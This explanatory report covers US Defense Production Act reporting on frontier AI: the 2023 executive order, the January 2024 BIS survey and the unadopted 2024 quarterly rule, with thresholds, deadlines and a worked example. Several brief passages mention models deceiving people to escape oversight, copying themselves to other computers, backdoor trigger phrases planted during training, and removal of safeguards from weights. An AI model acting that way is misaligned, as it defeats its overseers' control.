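# Quarterly Defense Production Act reporting on frontier AI development in the United States

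## What is the Defense Production Act, and why was it used for AI?

The Defense Production Act (the Act) is a 1950 US law that lets the president direct, finance and survey private industry for national defense. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), which used the Act to make companies report to the government on the training of their most powerful AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and industry surveys, sent AI companies a first mandatory questionnaire on January 26, 2024. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a regulation (the proposed rule) in the Federal Register (2024) that would have replaced this single questionnaire with quarterly reports. BIS took public comments until October 11 but never issued a final version. President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order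 on January 20, 2025, and the quarterly reports never began.

### A Korean War law

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the war in Korea. The original law had seven parts, called titles. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, four of them granted powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. Congress let those four expire in 1953, and Titles I, III and VII remain.

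Under Title I, a company that receives a priority order from the government must accept it and fill it ahead of other customers' orders, by a date the government sets. Under Title III, the president can offer loans, loan guarantees, grants and promises to buy so that companies expand production of something the country needs for its defense. Administrations still use Title III heavily. In October 2026, for example, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

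Title VII contains the rest of the Act's provisions. It defines the Act's terms, allows the government to make voluntary agreements with industry and to block certain corporate transactions, and gives the president the power to obtain information from businesses. The AI reports relied only on this last power, which is in section 705. The 2023 order did not use the Act to make any AI company build, sell or stop building anything.

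The law's scope has grown considerably since 1950. At first, "national defense" meant the work of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other defense agencies. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Presidents have since used the Act for missiles, vaccines, baby formula and clean energy. By 2023, it was not unusual to apply the Act outside the arms industry, but the government was seeking a new kind of information.

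Most of the Act also expires on a set date unless Congress extends it. This sunset clause has been in the law from the beginning. The Congressional Research Service, in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), counted at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past forty years. Each renewal gives Congress a chance to amend the law or drop parts of it, as it did in 1953, and gives critics of a particular use a chance to object.

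### How an ordinary industrial base survey works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used section 705 to send questionnaires to whole industries long before anyone considered applying it to AI. BIS has reported completing more than 60 of these industrial base surveys since 1986.

A survey usually starts when another agency, such as the Air Force, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA, is worried about an industry but has no legal power to make its companies answer questions. BIS, which has that power, drafts a questionnaire, tests it on outside experts and a few companies, and sends it to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews whether federal paperwork is necessary. BIS and the requesting agency then choose the recipients together.

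BIS can survey anyone likely to hold relevant information, under the procedures it published in the Federal Register as *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015). This can include a supplier of raw materials several transactions away from the finished product, a university, a nonprofit or a government agency.

Anyone who gets the letter must reply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may excuse a recipient that has no physical presence in the United States, has been in business for less than a year or has nothing to do with the technology. A confidentiality agreement with a customer does not excuse a company from replying, because the duty under the Act overrides private contracts. If a company ignores the survey, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can then ask a federal court to enforce it. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable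 by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would matter little to a company the size of Google, which would have more reason to comply with a court order because a judge can enforce it through contempt proceedings.

The questions are mostly typical of a business census and cover employment, suppliers, customers, finances, research spending, investment and competitors, usually for the past three years, with estimates for one year ahead. *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 request to keep the program running, estimates that a survey takes an average of 11 hours to fill in and that about 28,000 companies are surveyed a year. It budgets for four federal employees at a total cost of $576,876 a year. Its cost estimate assumes that only three quarters of the questionnaires are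 returned, although all are mandatory.

BIS must keep each company's answers confidential unless the head of the bureau finds that withholding them would harm the national defense, and the public cannot obtain them through freedom of information requests. BIS instead releases a report with combined figures and recommendations, typically 12 to 18 months after the original request. Other agencies can use the report to decide what to buy, which suppliers to support or which rules to change.

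Two surveys illustrate the range. In June 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security began one on the space industry with the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites. According to the bureau's *U.S. Space Industry 'Deep Dive'*, the purpose was to understand the network of companies behind the country's space programs, of which the government had seen little beyond the top layer. Another survey went out on November 16, 2026, to about 500 companies and other organizations in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. The military wants to print spare parts near where it needs them, but qualifying a printed part can take years of testing. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), the questions cover machine use, powder supplies, software and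 capital spending, and the answers are meant to shape common standards and future purchases.

The AI questionnaire of January 2024 formally belongs to this series. BIS lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among its recent surveys, alongside ones on drug ingredients and flu vaccines. A report that arrives 12 to 18 months after the request is useful for an industry whose factories last for decades, but in AI it would often describe models that their makers had already replaced. This is one practical reason to want reports every quarter.

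### How companies train an AI model

The 2023 order targeted what it called dual-use foundation models, which are broadly capable AI models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. The reporting duties are hard to understand without knowing roughly how a company produces such a model.

A language model, the best-known kind, starts as a huge collection of random numbers, called the model weights. Training software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model predicts the next word or piece of a word (a "token"). The software measures how wrong the prediction was and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, until the predictions become good. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the text already contains the right answer; the term for this in the order's definition is "self-supervision".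 Developers then train the model further, for instance on sample conversations or on problems whose answers a computer can check.

All of this is arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, so one can count the steps. In a standard design, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a guess about one token, and in about four more when the software works out the correction. That gives a common rule of thumb:

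total operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. This was the main reporting threshold in the 2023 order.

The reporting threshold is based on the number of operations used in training, even though the concern is what a model can do, largely because that number is available early. A developer can calculate it before training begins, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and the hours they will run, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Larger counts have also tended to go with more capable models, and they cost so much that only a few companies reach them, which keeps small firms from having to report. But the count is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, developers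 get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold can miss models that it would once have caught.

No single chip can do this work in a useful time. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs at best about 10^15 operations per second and would need some 3,000 years to reach 10^26. Companies therefore network many thousands of chips in one place into a computing cluster that works as one machine. The proposed rule covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of that speed, so about a month is more realistic. Clusters of this size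 are hard to hide and slow to build, so they are also useful to ask about.

At the end of training, the company has a file containing the model's finished weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards with some further training. This is why the government is interested in who has the weights and how well they guard them.

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, most often by dedicated teams that act as an adversary would. A tester might pose as someone trying to make a biological weapon to see how much the model helps, or ask the model to look for security holes in software. Companies run these tests before release, and the results can show dangerous abilities that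 the public has no way to see.

### Why the White House turned to the Act

In 2023, Congress had passed no law regulating the development of advanced AI, and the White House relied on voluntary commitments from companies instead. On July 21, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The White House published these commitments as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). When eight more companies joined in September, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

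It was about right to call the companies' promises a bridge. They included sharing information with governments, but in the July list this meant best practices, attempts to get around safeguards, and technical collaboration. The list did not oblige a company to tell anyone that it had begun training a new model, or to hand over the results of a particular test. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might have pursued a company that broke a public promise, but a company that quietly withdrew or read its promise narrowly had little to fear. The promises also applied only to the companies that had made them.

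An executive order could not close this gap by itself. A president can direct federal agencies, but he generally needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies. Section 705 appeared to provide that authority, and BIS already had regulations, penalties, confidentiality rules and staff who knew how to run a mandatory survey. BIS issued the AI questionnaire 88 days after Biden signed the order, while a new statute might have taken years or never passed.

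Officials explained the purpose in two different ways. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (quoted in Mintz, *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones*, 2024). BIS gave a national defense rationale, in keeping with the Act. Its proposed rule argued that makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government had to know which companies could develop the most powerful models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defense work. BIS added that adversaries might also use such models and that the defense industry had to prepare for this.

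The same test results bear on both public safety and military supply, but the Act is about national defense. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, argued that Biden's use of the Act "stretches the statute beyond its textual and historical purposes". In the Center's view, those purposes concerned the production, stockpiling and acquisition of tangible goods.

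## What did the 2023 executive order make AI developers report?

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act from companies that develop the most powerful AI models and from anyone who owns a very large computing cluster. Section 4.2(b) set the thresholds for which models and clusters counted.

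The order formally bound the Secretary of Commerce, so developers had nothing to file until the Commerce Department asked them. The reporting therefore depended largely on which companies the department asked and what questions it included.

### What model developers had to report

The reporting requirement covered any company "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. It applied "on an ongoing basis", so a single report would not satisfy it. The order did not explain how a company demonstrates an intent. A firm that had bought the chips and scheduled training would presumably have qualified, but it is less clear whether a firm that had only told investors of its ambitions would have.

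Such a company had to tell the government about its current and planned work on training, developing or producing these models. It also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures it used to protect the training process from "sophisticated threats". Without these protections, an intruder might tamper with the training data or software to plant a hidden flaw, such as a phrase that makes the finished model ignore its safeguards. The developer's ordinary tests could easily miss such a flaw.

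The company also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what it did to protect them. The owner and the possessor can differ, as when a developer owns the weights but a cloud company stores them and a business partner runs a copy. Reporting who possesses the weights is no longer useful once the developer has published them for anyone to download.

Finally, the company had to report how the model performed in red-team tests and what it had done in response, for example extra training to make the model refuse dangerous requests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, was supposed to write guidance for these tests. But NIST had 270 days to do so, and the Commerce Department had only 90 days to start requiring reports. Until the guidance existed, companies had to hand over any results they had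 on four subjects:

- how far the model makes it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of them;
- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, as a model does when it operates a web browser;
- whether it can copy itself or spread to other computers.

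The order required companies to report their tests but not to run any. A company that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon could truthfully answer that it had no results. Officials would still have learned from that answer that no one had checked. Developers also did not have to wait for the government's reaction before training or releasing a model.

BIS later described the duty more broadly. Its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), summarized section 4.2(a) as also requiring other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities and risks of concern to national security. Section 4.2(a) contains no such item. The addition is open-ended, so officials could have used it to ask about almost anything.

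### What cluster owners had to report

Owners of large computing clusters had much less to report. They had to disclose that they possessed, were acquiring or were developing a cluster, along with its location and total computing power, but not what it was for or who was using it. This requirement applied more widely, covering individuals and "other organizations or entities" as well as companies, so it would have included a university with a big enough cluster.

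These reports offered a partial check on what developers said about their models. If a company owned 100,000 chips in one place and reported no plans to train a large model, officials could ask how it was using the chips. The use might be innocent, since developers also use clusters to run finished models for customers.

### Which models counted

Under the order's definition, a dual-use foundation model is an AI model with all of these features:

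- its training data is broad;
- it generally uses self-supervision;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, which are the model weights;
- people can apply it in a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The last feature is the most important, and the order gave three examples of it. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many kinds of targets. Or it might escape human control or oversight by deceiving people or concealing what it does. Other serious risks could also count.

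A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using its dangerous abilities. This makes sense if the concern includes theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

The temporary list of four test subjects omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are in the definition. It also omits deception, although it includes a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, which could be a way of escaping control. The four subjects were a minimum, however, and BIS could ask about the rest.

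### Why the order needed interim thresholds

This definition depends on a model's abilities, which are unknown before training. Even after training, what counts as "high levels of performance" or "serious risk" is a matter of judgment. But companies had to report planned training too, so they needed a test they could apply in advance.

The order left this test to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then update the test regularly. That process could easily have taken longer than 90 days. Section 4.2(b) therefore supplied numbers to use in the meantime:

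| What had to be reported | Interim threshold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training | None |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | None |
| A computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI | Machines in a single data center, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second |

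The network condition distinguished a cluster from a building full of unrelated computers. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange the corrections they calculate, and a slow connection would leave them idle. Because a cluster had to be at a single site, a company that linked several smaller data centers to train one model might have had no cluster to report, although it would still have had to report the model.

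Biological sequence data consists of strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. A model trained on them can learn to generate new proteins or genes, much as a language model generates sentences. The order did not explain why the threshold for these models was a thousand times lower, but it was probably because a specialized model could become dangerous with far less training than a general one. A model with 10 billion weights reaches 10^23 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens, which would take around 100 H100 chips about a month. A well-funded university laboratory could do this with a cluster a thousandth of the size that had to be reported.

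Biological models of this kind fit the order's definition badly. Ten billion weights is less than "tens of billions", and a model that handles only gene sequences is not useful in a wide range of contexts. Section 4.2(b) required compliance for "any model" above the thresholds, which suggests that the thresholds replaced the definition for the time being. But one could also read them as an extra condition, in which case few biological models would have counted. In September 2024 BIS planned to cover biological models in a separate survey. There is no public sign that it sent one before Trump revoked the order.

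The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced replacements for the interim numbers before publishing the proposed rule. That rule never took effect, so the interim numbers seem to have applied for as long as the order did.

### The separate duty on cloud providers

Section 4.2(c) covered foreign developers that rent computing power from American cloud companies, since the duties on developers and cluster owners would have revealed little about them. It required the Secretary of Commerce to propose a regulation, also within 90 days, that would make the cloud companies report these customers. Each report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

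This duty concerned large models with abilities that someone could use for malicious cyber activity. Its interim threshold was harder to reach, because the training had to use more than 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster that met the conditions in the table. A foreign developer could have stayed below the threshold by using a cluster half the required size for twice as long.

Some foreign customers buy from a foreign reseller instead of directly from the American company. The planned regulation would have required the American company to stop supplying any reseller that did not report its customers' training runs. Section 4.2(d) gave the Secretary 180 days to propose a further regulation on checking customers' identities. It would have required resellers to keep records of each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses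 used to access the account.

The legal basis for all of this was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, not the Defense Production Act. This 1977 law lets the president control transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The 2023 order relied on the emergency that President Barack Obama had declared over malicious cyber activity in April 2015. Using the 1977 law made practical sense because Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government obtain information, but the 1977 law also lets it forbid a transaction, which it would need to do to cut off a reseller. However, the 1977 law applies only where there is a foreign interest, so the government could not have used it to make an American company report on a model that it trained at home for its own use.

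Suppose an American company rents a cluster of 100,000 chips from a cloud provider to train a new model. Under section 4.2(a), the company would report its training plans, its security measures, who holds the weights and, later, its test results. The provider would report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, but not who is using it. If the customer were a foreign company, the provider would also have to name the customer and report the training run.

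On January 26, 2024, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo said her department was "beginning the process" of requiring the cloud reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*. The department had proposed a draft rule by January 29, but it does not appear to have issued a final version before Trump revoked the order.

### The survey of January 2024

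The 90-day deadline for starting the Defense Production Act reports was Sunday, January 28, 2024. BIS sent out its mandatory survey on the Friday before. That same day, Raimondo said at an event held by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, that companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety results for officials to review. The quotation comes from a public tracker of the order's implementation by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI.

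Taken literally, Raimondo's description covers many more models than the order did, since companies train many language models with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), mentions only models trained with a significant amount of computing power. Raimondo was probably simplifying, but her remark is one of the few public descriptions of the survey by an official responsible for it.

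On January 29 the White House declared all of the order's 90-day tasks complete. Its summary of the work, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), emphasized safety test results and added that the same companies had to report large computing clusters. Stanford HAI was more cautious and marked both reporting duties as "in progress". It noted that the Commerce Department had not disclosed which companies had to comply and that Raimondo had not explicitly mentioned clusters. By the end of May it had found no further conclusive evidence.

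Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Two companies could therefore both have tested whether their models could help someone make biological weapons and still have produced results that nobody could compare. For example, one might have asked its model some written questions, while the other had biologists work with its model for weeks. To interpret the results, BIS would have needed to know how each company had tested.

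Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told a House subcommittee in May that the survey was meant to show how developers were building frontier models and keeping them safe and secure, according to a summary of the hearing by SIFMA, a securities industry trade association. At another House hearing, a member called the use of the Defense Production Act for the survey illegal.

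In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called its initial round of questions a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The word "pilot" fits because the order required information on an ongoing basis, and BIS had started with a single round.

### What became public about the answers

No official source names a company that received or answered the survey. The proposed rule describes the recipients only as "companies identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 are the obvious candidates, but this is a guess.

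The proposed rule's wording also means that BIS chose the recipients, so it may never have contacted a developer it had overlooked. BIS may also never have contacted a business that owned a large cluster and rented it out without training models itself, since the description mentions only model developers.

At least some companies did report to the Commerce Department. In October 2024, a year after Biden signed the order, the White House published a list of the administration's achievements, *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). According to this list, companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. This is the fullest official account of what companies reported, and it contains no company names, numbers or findings. It also doesn't mention how companies protected their model weights, which the order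 required them to report, but the omission may mean nothing in such a short summary.

In the proposed rule published in the Federal Register, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them technology companies with ample resources. Zero is a strange lower limit, because BIS had sent out a mandatory survey on the subject more than seven months earlier. It may have chosen a wide range to avoid revealing anything from the confidential answers.

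In the same passage, BIS noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the computing used for "all or virtually all models in use". If so, it is unclear which models the red-team results covered. Companies may have reported tests on unreleased models, in which case the survey gave the government an early look at them. BIS may also have asked about models below the threshold, which would fit Raimondo's description. In that case, the government may mostly have received results for products already on the market.

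The official statements do not show how many companies BIS surveyed, whether all of them replied in full, or whether BIS ever had to threaten a subpoena. They also do not show whether any test result alarmed officials or whether any agency changed a decision because of what it read. The confidentiality rules for industrial base surveys explain much of this missing information, but on its usual schedule BIS would have published a report with combined figures in the first half of 2025 or soon after, and it does not appear to have done so.

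## What would the 2024 proposed rule have required every quarter?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed adding a new section, 702.7, to its regulations on industrial base surveys. In an ordinary survey, BIS chooses the recipients and sends them a questionnaire. Under section 702.7, companies would have first emailed BIS a short notice each quarter, and BIS would then have sent them questions. This would have fixed a weakness of the January 2024 survey, which could reach only developers BIS already knew about. BIS never adopted the section. In 2026, the survey regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, still ended at section 702.6.

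### Who had to report

The duty would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", which the proposed text in the Federal Register defined as a US citizen or permanent resident, an organization formed under US law (including its foreign branches), or any individual in the United States. Universities and research centers would have counted as companies, even if they did not aim to make a profit.

The American subsidiary of a foreign developer would therefore have had to report, but a foreign developer with no American entity would not, even if it rented a cluster in Virginia. The government would have had to learn about that developer from the separate cloud reports. Read literally, the definition also covered an American engineer who ran a large training job for a laboratory abroad, although BIS is unlikely to have intended this.

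### Which activities counted

The proposed rule would have required a notice for either of two "applicable activities": conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a sufficiently large computing cluster. To decide whether a training run required a notice, a developer would only have had to count operations, without determining whether its model met the order's long definition of a dual-use foundation model.

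BIS took most of its numbers from the 2023 order but changed some of the conditions:

| | Interim threshold in the 2023 order | Proposed section 702.7 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations in training | None; BIS planned a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
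| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

The change from "training" to "a training run" could have affected whether a model passed the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations for a model's initial training and another 0.5 × 10^26 to train it further on problems with checkable answers. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 passes the threshold, but neither stage does by itself. The proposed rule defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which leaves open whether the two stages are one process. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), the trade group called the definition unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that did not count.

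The higher network speed required for clusters would have excluded some machines with slower connections, but probably few of the clusters built for the newest models, since H100 clusters typically use 400-gigabit connections. Dropping the single-site condition would have covered more clusters. A company with several linked buildings on one campus could have had a reportable cluster even if no building was large enough alone. The machines still had to be "transitively connected by data center networking", meaning that a chain of fast links joined them. It is unclear whether a fast cable between two cities would have qualified.

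"Sparsity" is a shortcut that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Chip makers often advertise speeds that assume this shortcut, which doubles the advertised speed of an H100, so BIS excluded it. BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Otherwise a developer could have halved its total by counting the pair as one.

But BIS did not say which numerical precision companies should use when counting operations. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster of 60,000 H100s would exceed 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision but fall well short at 16-bit. CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), in SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), wanted a consistent way to count. Both recommended the principles for counting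 training operations drawn up by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

A laboratory that trained a biological model with 10^24 operations would have owed BIS no quarterly notice. The planned separate survey would have faced a problem with the order's lower threshold, which applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. The youth advocacy group Encode Justice illustrated the problem in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. Suppose one model's training data is 60% biological, and another's is 40% biological but twice as large in total. The second model has learned from a third more biological data, yet only the first would count if "primarily" means more than half.

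### Notices, questions and deadlines

Notices would have been due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, about two weeks after each quarter ended. Each notice would have had to cover applicable activities in the quarter that had just ended and those planned for the next six months, a reading shared by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). A notice on April 15 would have had to include plans up to October 15. Because notices were due every three months and covered plans for the next six, BIS would normally have heard about a planned training run twice before it began.

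How much warning the government got would have depended on when a company considered a training run to be planned. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked BIS to clarify the term, pointing out that a start-up might have an early idea, or a plan without the resources to carry it out, and not think of notifying anyone. BIS did not define "plan", though it did define "knowledge", a word that appears nowhere else in section 702.7. A company could have argued that a run was not planned until its board had approved the money, which would have shortened the warning.

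After receiving a notice, BIS would have sent questions. The proposed text gave BIS no deadline for this, but it gave companies several:

- 30 calendar days to answer the questions;
- 14 days to resubmit a notice or an answer that BIS found incomplete, as many times as necessary;
- 7 days to answer any further questions meant to clarify the earlier answers, with the option to ask for more time.

The text mentioned extensions only for the clarifying questions.

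BIS would have had to ask about four topics: training plans and the security of training, the ownership and protection of model weights, red-team results, and any other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. It could also have asked about other topics. All four required topics concern models, although the order also required owners of computing clusters to report their location and computing power. Unless BIS wrote separate questions for cluster owners, a company that only rented out computing power could have received questions that mostly did not apply to it.

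In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, identified two problems with the rule's red-team question. BIS's introduction to the rule mentioned the 2023 order's four test subjects, such as biological weapons, but the binding text did not. Companies would also have had to report what they had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests", but if a test measures how well a model helps someone make a biological weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model.

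METR supported the rule and suggested specific results that BIS could request. These included the model's score on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and the outcome of experiments that compare how well people plan a biological attack with and without the model's help. METR also wanted companies to report how much time the participants had and whether the developer had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests. These details would have made it easier to compare companies, which was hardly possible with the January 2024 survey because there was no common testing standard.

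SIIA's comment contains some of the few public hints about what that survey asked. SIIA wanted future questions to focus less on a "pause" in development or deployment and more on whether a company had the right safeguards. It also objected that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release, and it warned that the benchmarks collected to measure general performance were imperfect and would change. BIS probably asked about all three subjects in January, although SIIA did not quote the questionnaire.

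Several groups doubted that answers from management would be enough. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, recommended a confidential channel through which employees could contact BIS. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, made a similar proposal that also included quarterly interviews with employees from different teams. These measures could have helped BIS notice a misleading report, but they would have been a bigger change to the survey program than better wording, since an ordinary industrial base survey relies only on a company's own answers.

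A company that stopped all applicable activities would still have had to email BIS in each of the next seven quarters to confirm that it had nothing to report. After that, it could have stopped sending these emails until it had a new activity to report.

### An example, from plan to finished model

A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second needs 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to complete 10^26 operations at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it needs about 29 days.

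Now take an invented company called Alder. It is building a cluster twice as fast, with a maximum of 2 × 10^20 operations per second, and wants to use it for a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. At 40% of full speed, this takes:

3 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 2 × 10^20) = 3.75 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 43 days

The cluster will be ready on September 1. Training will start on November 1 and end on December 14, and Alder hopes to release the model on January 20. If the rule had been in force, and if BIS had taken about two weeks to send questions in April and ten days in January, the main events would have been these:

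| Date | What happens | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | First notice | Alder is building a cluster. The training run starts 17 days too late to be included. |
| May 29 | Answers to BIS's questions of April 29 | Alder also plans a large training run, because the questions cover all planned training, with no six-month limit. |
| July 15 | Second notice | The run will start within six months. |
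| October 15 | Third notice | The cluster is ready, and the run will start soon. |
| November 1 to December 14 | Training | Alder owes no new notice during this time. |
| January 15 | Fourth notice | The run has taken place. |
| January 20 | Release of the model | The public can use the model before BIS has its test results. |
| February 24 | Answers to BIS's questions of January 25 | BIS receives the red-team results and learns who has the finished weights and how Alder protects them. |

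BIS would also have sent questions after the July and October notices. Alder's answers could have described its security in more detail, and perhaps some early tests, but not the finished model. BIS would have known about the run more than five months before it began, but would have received the main test results five weeks after release. Alder could have volunteered the results earlier, but the rule would not have required it to do so or to wait for a response from BIS.

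BIS would have had much less warning of a sudden decision. Suppose Alder already has its cluster and decides on October 20 to train another model of the same size, starting on October 25. The run ends on December 7, but Alder does not have to report it until January 15, 39 days later. Large runs usually take longer than five days to prepare, but a company that already has the chips, data and software could move quickly.

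If Alder started nothing new after its first model, it would still have had to send seven statements. The first would have been due on April 15 after the model's release and the last on October 15 of the following year, 22 months after training ended. A developer that trained a large model every year would never have reached the seventh statement.

### How much work would it have been?

BIS estimated that the reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, which was its highest estimate, each would spend an average of 333 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's time. An ordinary industrial base survey takes 11 hours on average. BIS planned to collect the new reports under its existing paperwork approval for surveys and saw no need to change the overall estimate for the program.

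Business groups thought 333 hours was far too low. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) said each report would require work from lawyers and from the people who run a company's computing infrastructure, build and test its models, and forecast customer demand. CCIA and SIIA also based their objections on their members' experience. None of the three offered its own estimate. The Chamber also misread BIS's figure as a maximum. If only five companies had to report, the same 5,000 hours would come to 1,000 hours each.

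Even if reporting had taken ten times as long as BIS estimated, or 3,330 hours a year, the cost to each company would have been small. The work would have required fewer than two full-time employees. By comparison, a training run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million hours of H100 time at 40% of full speed, which would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per hour. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, called the costs minimal relative to those of developing large models or running clusters. The reports might still have taken up the time of specialists who are hard to replace, such as the people who test models for dangerous abilities.

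Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, Bullock (2024) said in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the rule required little besides "an e-mail or two" every few months. That fairly describes the notices but not the answers. Bullock also found that none of the leading AI companies that commented opposed mandatory reporting in principle. According to Bullock's summary, Anthropic asked for semiannual reports, more time to answer, some changes to the definitions and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit how it used that information.

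The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called on BIS to withdraw the rule. It objected on legal grounds to the use of the Defense Production Act, and complained of "unnecessary red tape" and of reports that would continue indefinitely. Active developers would indeed have had to keep reporting with no end date.

CCIA also thought BIS officials would struggle to review so much information quickly, and SIIA warned that the volume could make the information less useful. This burden on BIS seems a stronger objection than the cost to companies. Fifteen companies answering every quarter would have produced 60 sets of technical answers a year, and BIS budgets for only four federal employees in its whole survey program. If BIS could not read the answers in time, quarterly reporting would have had little advantage over annual reporting.

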